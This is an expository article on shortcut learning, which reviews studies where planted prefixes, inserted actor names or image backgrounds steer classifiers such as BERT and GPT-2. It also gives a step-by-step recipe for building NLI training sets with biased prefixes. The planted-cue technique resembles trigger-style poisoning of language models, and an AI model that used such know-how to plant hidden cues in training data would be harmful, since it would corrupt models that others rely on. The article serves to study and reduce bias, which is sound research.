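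They illustrated this by brightening the dog pictures and darkening the cat pictures in a standard photo dataset. A network trained on the altered pictures scored 100% on test pictures with the same alteration and 43.2% on untouched ones, which is worse than chance. Whiskers and ears were still visible in the training pictures, but brightness alone was enough to tell cats from dogs.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) later defined the effect formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a linear approximation of a network trained with the usual classification loss. They also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get them all right by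 finding the arrows. In their view, the harm comes from failing to learn chess rather than from learning the arrows. Starvation can even help when the dominant feature is just as reliable in the test data, because neglecting the weaker features protects the network from fitting noise.

The proofs so far concern simple or simplified networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network without linear approximations. The intended feature is whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone, much as neither sentence of an NLI pair should determine the label by itself. A third input agrees with the label in most examples. The network learned this third input first and exponentially fast, which suppressed the intended feature. When the correlation was close enough to perfect, accuracy tended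 to 100% on examples where the third input agreed with the label and to 0% where it didn't, even with enough data to learn the intended feature on its own.

It is less clear how long the spurious feature's early lead lasts. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, when the correlation is weaker, the network eventually learns the intended feature too, without forgetting the spurious one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves only that the spurious feature leads early in training, provided that it is strong enough after a discount for its imperfect correlation. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, networks that classified coloured digits learned colour first but later relied mainly on shape. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the bias towards colour,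 while random noise in the pictures increased it. An early shortcut can therefore fade, but someone who stops training early or has few counterexamples cannot count on this.

### The cheating prefix on SNLI

He and colleagues tested the effect of the cheating rate directly. They put a label name and the word "and" before each SNLI hypothesis, so that "A man is asleep" might become "neutral and A man is asleep". In the training and development sets, the label name was chosen according to the cheating rate. In the test set it was always random, so it couldn't help a classifier. They trained DA, ESIM and BERT, three of the classifiers from the HANS study. Without any prefix, these scored 85.3%, 88.0% and 90.8%, respectively.

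Low cheating rates had little effect on the three models' accuracy. Above 0.6 their accuracy fell markedly, and at 0.9 it was about 20% lower than without the prefix. At 1.0 they did no better than guessing. BERT was slightly more robust than the other two, which He and colleagues tentatively attribute to its pretraining.

The table of ratios helps explain this curve. At a cheating rate of 0.6, a classifier that read only the prefix would be right on 73% of the training examples, well below the models' accuracy from the sentences. The ratio at that rate is 5.5, which can overturn only fairly uncertain judgements. At 0.9, the prefix alone is right 93% of the time, more often than BERT is from the sentences, and it outweighs any judgement weaker than 28 to 1.

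The average also understates the harm a wrong prefix does, because a random prefix matches the correct label a third of the time. If BERT's accuracy fell 20 percentage points to about 71%, and if it was nearly always right when the prefix matched the label, then its accuracy was only about 56% when the prefix didn't match.

A shortage of counterexamples in absolute terms is not a good explanation for the fall. At a cheating rate of 0.9, about 37,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs still have a wrong prefix. The 15,000 counterexamples that corrected BERT's reliance on word overlap were fewer, but they made the odds between the labels roughly even. Here the matching prefixes outnumber the mismatching ones by 14 to 1. He and colleagues also trained a model on just the examples that did not carry a deliberately matched prefix. It did much better than ordinary training at high cheating rates,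 though it had far less data. (Their own method for reducing bias, which did not need to know about the prefix, lost at most about 5%.)

#### Why a cheating rate of 1.0 is different

At 1.0, the denominator of the ratio is zero. Every training example fits both "compare the sentences" and "read the first word", so more examples of the same kind cannot show which rule people intended. The pictures of stars and moons were ambiguous in the same way, since they fitted both shape and location. He et al. conclude that nothing steers the learner away from the prefix, and that fixing the problem takes more information, such as additional or altered examples.

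The training data did not require the models to rely on the prefix, since a classifier that compared the sentences would have had the same training accuracy. Such a classifier would also have passed the test, but all three models scored at chance, as would a classifier that only repeats a random prefix. Their preference for the prefix must therefore have come from the models and the training procedure, plausibly because a single recurring token has an early advantage.

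### Inside a classifier that uses a shortcut

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) looked for the parts of a network that carry out this kind of rule. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model that reads from left to right, to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews. Their inserted cue was an actor's name within the review rather than a prefix. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. Each appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews.

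That was enough to change the results a great deal:

| True label | Original name | "Positive" name inserted | "Negative" name inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

Averaged over the two labels, the misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points. At a frequency of 1%, the model misclassified almost every review with a misleading name. Even a rare cue can therefore be dangerous, because each of these names predicted the label perfectly whenever it appeared in training. Its rarity affected only how often the model could learn from it. Names that predicted the label imperfectly did less harm. When a name had a frequency of 0.1% and 80% of its appearances were in one class, accuracy fell by about 4 points.

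Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible for the shortcut. They ran the model on a review with the shortcut name and again with a neutral name of the same length. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second, and measured how much each label's score changed. A component is part of the mechanism if replacing its output changes the scores a lot.

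The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last layers, which Eshuijs and colleagues call Label Heads. An attention head copies information from some positions in the text to others, and it learns which positions to favour. The Label Heads copied information from the actor's name to the final position, where the model gives its answer. They attended more to the shortcut name than to random names, and the information they copied already favoured one label. Much of the information they used came from an early layer that processes each word separately.

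Two interventions support this account. Eshuijs and colleagues first gave the model a neutral name but inserted the activity that the "negative" name would have caused in these components. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. They then switched off the Label Heads. Misleading names now lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point.

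Eshuijs and colleagues describe the mechanism as a premature decision, made before the model has processed the complete input. The Label Heads sit near the end of the network and act after every word has passed through the earlier layers, but the information they copy is premature. In a left-to-right model, the position of the name has no access to later words, so a label preference stored there cannot depend on how the review continues. A prefix at the very start of a text would be a more extreme case, because its position has access to none of the text. This reasoning does not apply to BERT, in which every position can draw on the whole input.

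The mechanism also varied with the training data. A few components produced nearly all of the effect when the names were common, but the effect was spread across more of the network when they were rare. With rare names, the most important head also no longer distinguished clearly between shortcut names and random ones.

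## What does an image benchmark teach about controlling a correlation?

He and colleagues controlled their prefix with one number, the cheating rate. A designer can also choose which labels share a cue and how the pairing changes at test time. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) explored these choices in *Spawrious*, a benchmark (a shared dataset with a fixed way of scoring) of 152,064 generated images of bulldogs, corgis, dachshunds and labradors. The intended feature is the breed, and the spurious feature is the background, which is a beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain or snow scene.

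A script fills in a sentence template with a dog breed, a fur colour, a pose, a location and a time of day. Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, then generates a picture from the sentence. It sometimes leaves out the dog, so a captioning model describes each picture, and the script discards pictures whose captions lack key words such as "dog".

Collected photographs contain only the combinations of breed and background that people happened to photograph, and bulldogs in deserts are scarce. An image generator can produce any breed on any background, so the designer can set the share of each combination exactly. But the designer doesn't control everything in the picture, because Stable Diffusion generates a new dog each time and may generate dogs in snow differently from dogs in a jungle.

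### One-to-one and many-to-many correlations

In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own background, and all four share a fifth. In the hard version, one training set has 97% of the bulldogs in a jungle and 3% on the shared beach, and another has 87% and 13%. The other breeds are split in the same proportions, with mountains for dachshunds, snow for labradors and desert for corgis. At test time, every dog appears on a background that was paired with another breed in training, so the bulldogs are in the mountains.

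The benchmark provides two training sets so that a method can compare them and detect that the correlation is unstable. Ordinary training pools them. If they are equally large, 92% of the dogs are on their breed's own background and the other 8% are on the beach, which favours no breed. A classifier that relied on the background and guessed on beaches would score 94% in training and 0% at test. The training data contain no counterexamples, because no dog appears on another breed's background. By contrast, the prefix in He and colleagues' work gives the wrong label in about 7% of training examples, even at a cheating rate of 0.9.

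In the many-to-many design, two breeds share two backgrounds. In the hard version's training data, bulldogs and dachshunds appear equally often on beaches and in snow, while labradors and corgis appear in mountains and deserts. The background reveals the pair but not the breed, so a classifier that uses only the background can't exceed 50% accuracy in training. To do better, a classifier has to use the dog's appearance, but only enough to tell a bulldog from a dachshund or a labrador from a corgi. The two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds at test time, so a classifier that picks the pair from the background and then the breed from the dog would score 100% in training and 0% at test.

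Lynch and colleagues point out that this structure cannot be broken down into one-to-one correlations. In the many-to-many training data, the correlation between "is a bulldog" and "is in snow" is only 1/3, even though the correlation between the pair of breeds and the pair of backgrounds is exactly 1. In the one-to-one design, the correlation between a breed and its own background is about 0.95. Merging each pair of breeds into one class would produce a one-to-one correlation with two classes, but the classifier would then never have to tell a bulldog from a dachshund.

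### The 2023 results

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet18, a small image network pretrained on a large photo collection. They compared ordinary training with five methods meant to resist spurious correlations. One of these, GroupDRO, minimises the loss of the group of examples with the highest loss. The other four penalise the network in various ways when its features behave differently between the two training sets.

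| Accuracy on the shifted test set, ResNet18 | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 70% | 66% | 73% | 51% | 47% |
| GroupDRO | 69% | 72% | 61% | 75% | 52% | 53% |
| IRM | 71% | 68% | 64% | 73% | 42% | 45% |
| CORAL | 84% | 74% | 72% | 80% | 58% | 57% |
| CausIRL | 84% | 73% | 71% | 81% | 57% | 56% |
| MMD-AAE | 83% | 74% | 73% | 83% | 60% | 58% |

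On new pictures with the training correlations intact, every method scored 98% to 99%. Scores on the shifted pictures were far lower, but still well above the 0% that a classifier using only the background would get, so the networks must have learned a good deal about dogs. Their mistakes show that they also used the background. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common error after ordinary training was calling a dachshund a labrador, and the test dachshunds stood in snow, as the labradors had in training.

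The correlation is equally strong at all three difficulty levels, from "easy" to "hard", and only the assignment of backgrounds to breeds differs. Lynch and colleagues tried random assignments and graded them by how well ordinary training did, without offering a theory of why some are harder. In the many-to-many design, changing only the assignment lowered the accuracy of ordinary training from 73% to 47%. The easy many-to-many version was no harder than the easy one-to-one version. The result of a prefix experiment that uses a single assignment of prefixes to labels may therefore depend on which assignment was chosen.

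A larger network, ResNet50, raised the average for ordinary training from 63% to 70%. MMD-AAE, the best method on the small network, fell from 72% to 70%. No method reached 70% on the hard many-to-many version.

### Worst-group accuracy

An average can hide the examples on which a shortcut fails. Researchers therefore divide the test set into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the accuracy on the group with the lowest score. With Acc*g* for the accuracy on group *g*,

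worst-group accuracy = min over *g* of Acc*g*.

Waterbirds, an older and widely used benchmark, has four groups: waterbirds and landbirds, each on water and on land. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a ResNet50 normally on this set and got 93.6% accuracy overall but 74.9% on the worst group.

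Removing the 240 counterexamples lowered worst-group accuracy to 33.4%, although the training set shrank by only 5%. Most of the robust methods did even worse. DFR, which retrains the network's last layer on examples balanced across groups, dropped from 90.7% to 15.1% because it had no counterexamples left to balance with. Similarly, a cheating rate of 0.99 leaves a few counterexamples, while a rate of 1.0 leaves none.

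Worst-group accuracy is a minimum over groups, so chance alone pushes it down when the groups are small or numerous. Even four labels and four prefixes make sixteen groups, and each needs enough test examples for a reliable estimate.

### What later models score

The ResNet results are from 2023, and larger pretrained models have since done much better on the hard versions.

| Model and training | One-to-one hard: average / worst group | Many-to-many hard: average / worst group |
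|---|---|---|
| ViT-H-14, trained with ULE (2024) | – / 86% | – / 90% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G, one added layer (2026) | 88% / 78% | 80% / 52% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G, with DFR (2026) | 96% / 90% | 88% / 74% |
| OpenCLIP, one added layer (2026) | 71% / – | 51% / – |
| OpenCLIP, no training on the dogs (2026) | 90% / 82% | 92% / 82% |

The first row comes from *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), which introduced ULE, a method that trains one network to avoid the features a second network relies on. The other rows come from *$A^2$* by Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026). They trained only a simple classifier on top of unchanged pretrained networks, so these scores are not strictly for fine-tuning.

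The two OpenCLIP rows are the most informative. OpenCLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions, and it can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a corgi". It scored 92% this way on the hard many-to-many version. When Rammohan and colleagues instead trained a classifier on its features with the biased dog pictures, the classifier scored 51%. Both methods used the same pretrained network, so the network had the information needed to recognise the breeds, but the biased training data led the classifier to use something else. The 92% also suggests that few of the generated pictures show the wrong breed, an error that a caption check for the word "dog" would not have caught.

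Pretraining makes a large difference even among models trained on the same biased data. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports 81% test accuracy for DINOv2 and 37% for MoCo-v3 after training on the full Spawrious data. Its method also compresses a training set into a few synthetic pictures that summarise what a model uses. The pictures for DINOv2 showed recognisable dogs, while in those for MoCo-v3 only the backgrounds were clear.

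Skipping the biased training does not remove every shortcut, because pretraining data contain spurious correlations too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* introduces questions about images that involve 124 kinds of spurious correlation found in real datasets. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 35.0% correctly. That result overstates how often such models fail in general, because the questions were based on mistakes GPT-4o had made.

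### Do such benchmarks measure what they should?

People use these benchmarks to decide which robust method to adopt, so it matters whether the benchmarks agree. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that they often don't. In published results, the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a benchmark of everyday objects in different surroundings. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

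- **Failure of ordinary training.** A classifier trained in the ordinary way should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for a method to solve.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

Meeting the last requirement takes a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model normally and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which penalises the shortcut. They then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels of the worst group. Their statistic *K* is the logarithm of the second model's probability divided by the first's. A high *K* means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. *K* is 1.32 for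 Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which may be why the two benchmarks disagree.

Bell and colleagues set out to assess eight established benchmarks. ImageNetBG, which concerns photo backgrounds, met none of the requirements. MNLI, with negation words as the spurious feature, met the first two but not convergent validity. I would not put much weight on MNLI's failure to meet convergent validity, because *K* depends on the model, and they warn against comparing values from BERT with values from an image network. The only other text benchmark in their set was CivilComments, a collection of internet comments.

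They advise people to calculate *K* for their own data and pick the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. On six of eight datasets, this choice beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks, but by no more than 2.2 points. On one of the other two, it did 3.6 points worse.

Bell and colleagues did not assess Spawrious, but the scores above suggest that it meets the first two requirements. The DINOv2 classifier scored 80% on average and 52% on its worst group, and the 2023 methods scored between 45% and 58% on the hard many-to-many version. Whether Spawrious has convergent validity is still unknown.

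Another objection is that many test sets do not change the spurious correlation in a way that hurts models relying on it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) audited leading benchmarks and found that on most of them, models with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy. That pattern should disappear if the shift lowers the accuracy of models that use shortcuts. Averaging may be part of the explanation, since *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pooling different kinds of test examples can produce the pattern. This is another reason to score groups separately. Spawrious avoids leaving the shift to chance by reversing a correlation on purpose.

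### The same designs with text prefixes

Lynch and colleagues proposed text classification as future work, and both designs are easy to adapt to text. Suppose a classifier sorts news stories into four equally common topics, and a script puts one of four arbitrary words in front of each story.

| Label | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
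| World | amber | cobalt | amber or cobalt | ivory or olive |
| Sport | cobalt | ivory | amber or cobalt | ivory or olive |
| Business | ivory | olive | ivory or olive | amber or cobalt |
| Science | olive | amber | ivory or olive | amber or cobalt |

The training columns show the pairing without exceptions. To weaken it, the designer can follow Spawrious and give some stories a fifth, neutral word, or follow He and colleagues and give them one of the four words at random. Only the random words create counterexamples, and experiments on Waterbirds suggest that the choice between the two methods could change the results a great deal.

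The cheating rate *c* works for the many-to-many design too. With probability *c* the script picks one of the two words that belong to the label's pair, and otherwise it picks any of the four. A word from the label's own pair then has probability (1 + *c*)/4 and a word from the other pair (1 − *c*)/4, so each word favours its own pair of labels by

(1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*).

At a cheating rate of 0.9, this ratio is 19 (a log ratio of 2.9 nats) in the many-to-many design and 37 (3.6 nats) in the one-to-one design with four labels. The same cheating rate therefore gives a weaker cue in the many-to-many design, so a fair comparison has to match the ratios instead.

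The designs also lead to different mistakes. A classifier misled by a one-to-one shortcut labels a world story that begins with "cobalt" as sport. A classifier misled by a many-to-many shortcut labels a world story that begins with "ivory" as business or science, depending on the story's wording, but seldom as sport. In the many-to-many design, confusions within a pair therefore mostly reflect how hard the stories are to classify, while an excess of confusions across pairs suggests that the prefix is the cause. This works only if topics within a pair are about as similar as topics in different pairs, so the experiment is worth repeating with the labels paired differently.

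Text has a clear advantage over generated images because a script can put "amber" and then "ivory" in front of the same story, whereas Stable Diffusion produced a different dog for every background.

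## How do you build a training set with a biased prefix?

The smallest dataset of this kind has four different training examples. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) reduced inference to single letters. The premise and hypothesis are each "a" or "b", and the label is "true" if they match. They then added a "c" to the hypothesis of every true example in the training set, but not in the test set.

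| Premise | Hypothesis in training | Hypothesis in the test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ac | a | True |
| b | bc | b | True |
| a | b | b | False |
| b | a | a | False |

They trained a network on 1,000 such examples and tested it on 1,000 more, none of which had a "c". The network output "true" whenever there was a "c" and "false" whenever there wasn't, so it labeled every test example false and got half of them right.

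The cue here is a suffix, but a prefix used in the same way would cause the same problem. Only one class carries the suffix, so its absence is a cue for the other class, and a test without suffixes is biased toward that class. The suffix is also always a correct cue in training, so nothing in the training data favors the letter-matching rule over the suffix.

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov changed both features of the design. They marked non-entailed examples with "c" and entailed ones with "d", and made the mark agree with the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, which reduced the accuracy of comparing the letters from 100% to about 75%, below the roughly 85% achieved by following the mark. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 85% on the training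 data and 0% on a test in which every mark indicated the wrong label.

### A recipe for 30,000 examples

The recipe below applies the design of He and colleagues to 30,000 NLI pairs, at a cheating rate of 0.9.

1. Take 10,000 premises from SNLI, each with one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis. Set aside other premises for a development set and a test set of 3,000 pairs each.
2. Choose three prefixes and decide which label each one stands for.
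3. For every training pair, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.9, put the prefix for the true label in front of the hypothesis. Otherwise pick one of the three prefixes at random.
4. Log the original text, the true label, the prefix, the random number, and whether the script matched the prefix on purpose or picked it at random.
5. Add prefixes to the development set in exactly the same way.
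6. Make four copies of every test pair, one with each prefix and one with none.
7. Train one classifier on the biased set, one on the same pairs with random prefixes, and one on the same pairs without prefixes. Repeat with several random seeds.

The script matches about 27,000 prefixes on purpose. Of the other 3,000, about 1,000 match by luck. That makes about 28,000 pairs that agree with their prefix and 2,000 that conflict with it, spread as follows:

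| True label | Entailment prefix | Neutral prefix | Contradiction prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 9,333 | 333 | 333 |
| Neutral | 333 | 9,333 | 333 |
| Contradiction | 333 | 333 | 9,333 |

The ratio in each column is 28 to 1, as the formula for prefix evidence predicts. Chance usually shifts the number of counterexamples by fewer than 90. Shuffling the pairs within each label and assigning the prefixes by quota gives exact counts.

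The log is necessary because a prefix that matches by luck looks just like one that the script matched on purpose. Without the log, nobody could pick out the 3,000 randomly prefixed pairs from the finished dataset. He and colleagues trained one of their comparison models on this kind of subset. The stored random numbers also make it easier to compare cheating rates. If the script reuses them at a rate of 0.6, it matches on purpose only pairs that it also matched on purpose at 0.9, so less of the difference between the two results comes from chance.

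### Three meanings of "90%"

Two research teams can both report that 90% of their prefixes match the label and still have quite different datasets, depending on how they handle the other 10%. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, repeated He and colleagues' construction on MNLI and, like them, drew the remaining prefixes from those for all three labels. When Dranker and colleagues moved from letters to SNLI, they drew only from the prefixes for the two wrong labels. A third option is to give the remaining examples no prefix.

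| The other 10% of examples get | Agree | Conflict | No prefix | Prefix favours its label by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three prefixes | 28,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 28 to 1 |
| One of the two wrong prefixes | 27,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 18 to 1 |
| No prefix | 27,000 | 0 | 3,000 | No limit |

Like the shared beach in *Spawrious*, the bare version creates no counterexamples. It is the version most likely to mislead, because leaving the cue out of a tenth of the examples makes it seem milder.

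For this reason, Dranker and colleagues distinguish bias strength from bias prevalence. Strength is how reliably the cue indicates the label where it occurs, and prevalence is the share of examples that have the cue. Eshuijs and colleagues make the same distinction with their actor names, calling the two quantities purity and frequency. They also criticise earlier studies with planted words for covering only extreme cases. The cheating rate changes only strength, because every example has a prefix.

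### Choosing the task and the prefixes

A prefix mostly affects examples that are hard to classify, so a researcher needs to know how well the classifier does without any prefix to interpret a cheating rate. Two experiments used the same agreement rates, 70% in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but had very different results. Dranker and colleagues' BERT still labelled 79% of SNLI pairs correctly when every prefix was wrong. When Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) reversed their inserted tokens in the same way in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, their ordinarily trained classifiers scored 12% on whether book reviews were helpful, 15% on film genres and 42% on news topics.

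Several differences could explain this. Grunenwald and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels so that the text would not dominate. They inserted tokens throughout the text instead of once at the front, and they trained only a single layer on top of an unchanged DistilBERT. Anyone who copies their label noise should flip the labels before inserting the tokens, as they did, because flipping them afterwards breaks some of the matches between token and label and makes the cue weaker than planned.

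The choice of prefix words matters too. He et al. used the label names. A pretrained model has already learned these words, and if it answers by writing out a label name, it can copy the prefix. Results with label names might therefore depend on what the model learned in pretraining. An arbitrary symbol avoids most of this problem. Dranker et al. used the initial of each label in angle brackets, then tried several other sets of tokens and saw similar behaviour, so BERT does not seem to need a meaningful prefix to learn the shortcut.

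Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used tokens that never occur in the original data and added them to the model's vocabulary. A word that already occurs in the data keeps whatever correlation it had with the labels. Adding the new symbols to the vocabulary matters because some models convert every character missing from their vocabulary into the same "unknown" token, which would make three different symbols look identical to the classifier. Printing the tokens the model receives will show whether this has happened. The three prefixes should also have the same number of tokens, or length becomes a second cue.

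In NLI, the prefix belongs before the hypothesis if the aim is to imitate the natural cues there, as it was for He and colleagues. In tasks with a single text, a cue at the start is usually safe from truncation because programs usually shorten long texts by cutting off the end. Cues can also be inserted elsewhere. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) study how a few spurious tokens affect models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

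Bastings and colleagues also handled the labels differently. They inserted their tokens into extra copies of ordinary examples and labelled each copy according to its token, even when that label didn't fit the text. This suited their purpose of testing methods for finding the words that a classifier relies on. For studying shortcuts, it is better to keep the labels true. If a glowing review is labelled "negative" because of its token, following the token is the only rule that gives the right label, so a classifier that does so isn't neglecting a better rule.

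### Why the development set has to be biased too

A development set is held-back data that people use to choose settings such as the learning rate or to decide when to stop training. If the data someone collects have an unnoticed bias, their development set will have it too. An experiment that imitates this situation has to add the prefixes to the development set at the same rate as in the training set, as He and colleagues did. If the development set had random prefixes, the researcher would pick the settings that made the classifier rely least on the prefix. The final classifier would then look more robust than one that a person with only biased data could have chosen.

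The letter dataset shows how large this effect can be. Belinkov and colleagues tried two training methods designed to discourage the shortcut, each with dozens of settings. Some settings could not fit the biased training data at all, and the rest fit it perfectly. Of those that fit perfectly, some scored 50% on the test without the "c" and others scored 100%. The researchers could not have told the good settings from the bad ones using a biased development set, but with an unbiased one they would have picked a setting that scored 100%.

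Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, ran into this problem with one of their methods for reducing bias. The method had a setting that needed tuning, but none of their datasets had a development set with a suitable shift, so they tuned it on the test set. They call this an important caveat, but it does not affect their results for ordinary training, which had no such setting to tune.

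### One test set, four conditions

The four copies of each test pair are enough to work out a classifier's accuracy under every condition of interest:

- **Matched:** the copies with the right prefix count for 93.3% of the result and those with a wrong prefix for 6.7%, as in training.
- **Random:** all three prefixes count equally.
- **Reversed:** only the two wrong prefixes count, half each.
- **Absent:** only the bare copies count.

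The usual alternative is to build four separate test sets, with one randomly chosen prefix per pair. This works, but one condition can get easier sentences than another by chance. It also wastes data, because a matched test set of 3,000 pairs has only about 200 counterexamples, and an accuracy measured on 200 pairs can easily be off by five points or more. With the copies, all 3,000 pairs appear with a wrong prefix.

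In the reversed condition, each label's two wrong prefixes should occur equally often. If the script always gave entailed pairs the neutral prefix, neutral pairs the contradiction prefix, and contradictory pairs the entailment prefix, the condition would cover only three of the six possible mismatches between label and prefix, and those three might be unusually harmful or harmless.

In the absent condition, accuracy could drop simply because the classifier was trained only on hypotheses that began with a prefix. Comparing two conditions that both have prefixes avoids this problem. Asael and colleagues did this with two versions of the MNLI development set, one with prefixes assigned as in training and one with random prefixes. For an ordinary classifier, the accuracy gap between the two versions grew with the cheating rate.

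### The comparison models

A classifier may do badly on the reversed test because it learned the shortcut or because the unusual words in the prefix disrupted its predictions. The classifier trained with random prefixes helps separate these explanations. Its training data contained the same words in the same positions and equally often, but they were uncorrelated with the label.

The classifier trained without prefixes shows whether the inserted words disturb a model that has no experience of them. Dranker and colleagues included one, and it was hardly affected:

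| Share of test prefixes that match the label | BERT trained without prefixes | BERT trained with biased prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| 33% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| 0% | 88.9% | 79.2% |

The model trained without prefixes lost about one point between the top row and the bottom row. The biased model lost 14, so nearly all of its loss must come from what it had learned about the prefixes. The biased model did better than the other model in the top row, where the prefixes matched as often as in training.

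Another control is to change which prefix goes with which label. When Dranker and colleagues put the same prefix on every test pair, the prefix for "neutral" harmed the ordinarily trained model most. They suspect that neutral pairs are harder to classify, which would make the model rely more on the prefix. But with only one pairing of prefixes and labels, the symbol itself could also be responsible. Three rotations pair every prefix with every label once. If the prefix for "neutral" does the most harm in all three, the symbol is not the cause.

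Swapping the cues between labels matters even more when the cues already have meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" into negative ones, and they note that such names may carry associations from pretraining. A classifier trained in the standard way scored 76% on unaltered reviews, 87% when the inserted name was the one paired with the correct label, and 57% when it was the other name. Training a second classifier with the names swapped would show how much of this difference came from the training set and how much from associations learned in pretraining.

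The experiment also needs repeated runs, because accuracy on shifted tests varies much more between seeds than ordinary accuracy does, as it did for the hundred copies of BERT tested on HANS. In Dranker and colleagues' experiment, the biased model's standard deviation was 0.3 points when 80% of the prefixes matched and 1.5 points when none did. The seeds should vary both the assignment of prefixes and the training. Running five seeds for each of three pairings, five with random prefixes and five with no prefixes takes 25 training runs.

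Testing a classifier that sees only the prefix is quick and catches most programming errors. The classifier should score about 93.3% on the development set. If it scores 90% or 100%, the script probably used a different rule for the remaining tenth of the examples. Bastings and colleagues ran a similar check with test data in which the inserted tokens determined every label. BERT models trained on data containing the tokens scored at least 99.7%, while those trained without them scored 50%, which is chance.

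### Three kinds of cue on MNLI

A prefix can be useful to a classifier without naming the right label. Clark and colleagues built three versions of MNLI to compare different kinds of cue. In each version, they put a "0", "1" or "2" before the hypothesis, and each digit corresponds to one label.

In the familiar design, **Indicator**, the prefix digit matches the true label 80% of the time. If the two wrong digits are equally common, each digit is eight times as likely to appear with its own label as with either of the others.

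In **Excluder**, by contrast, the digit matches the true label only 3% of the time, so it nearly rules out one label but doesn't help choose between the other two. A classifier that read only the digit could score about 49% in training, compared with 80% for Indicator.

**Dependent** adds a second token at the end of the hypothesis. This token is "0" in 80% of the examples, and in those the digit at the front matches the label 90% of the time. In the rest it is "1", and the front digit is random. The last token thus shows when the front digit is reliable. Some methods for reducing bias assume that the cue is independent of the rest of the input once the label is fixed, and Clark and colleagues designed this version to violate that assumption. A numerical rating in a review would also violate it if ratings predicted the label well on one website and poorly on another.

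Their classifier was a recurrent network similar to ESIM, with pretrained word vectors, and not a fine-tuned language model. These are its results without any method for reducing bias:

| Design | Test with cues as in training | Test with random cues | Trained with random cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 86.5% | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Excluder | 83.6% | 68.1% | 78.9% |
| Dependent | 87.9% | 63.2% | 78.9% |

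The last column shows the network's accuracy when the digits were uninformative. Compared with that, the Indicator digits raised accuracy by about 8 points on the biased test and lowered it by about 10 on the shifted one.

The averages understate the effect of a misleading digit. Both tests use the same sentence pairs, so it is possible to work out the network's accuracy with a right digit, *r*, and with a wrong one, *w*. For Indicator,

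0.8*r* + 0.2*w* = 86.5 and (*r* + 2*w*)/3 = 69.4,

which gives about 94% for *r* and 57% for *w*. The same calculation for Excluder gives 85% when the digit belonged to a wrong label and 34% when it belonged to the true one. So the Excluder cue, which never told the network what the answer was, could push its accuracy down to about the level of guessing. A search for shortcuts that looks only for words which go with one label would miss a cue that works by elimination.

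Dependent did the most damage, although its front digit matches the label about 79% of the time overall, almost as often as in Indicator. This is probably because the network learned when to rely on the digit. After a final "0", the front digit favours its label by 18 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. Most pairs in the shifted test presumably still ended in "0", so the network relied most on the digit in the cases where it no longer helped predict the label.

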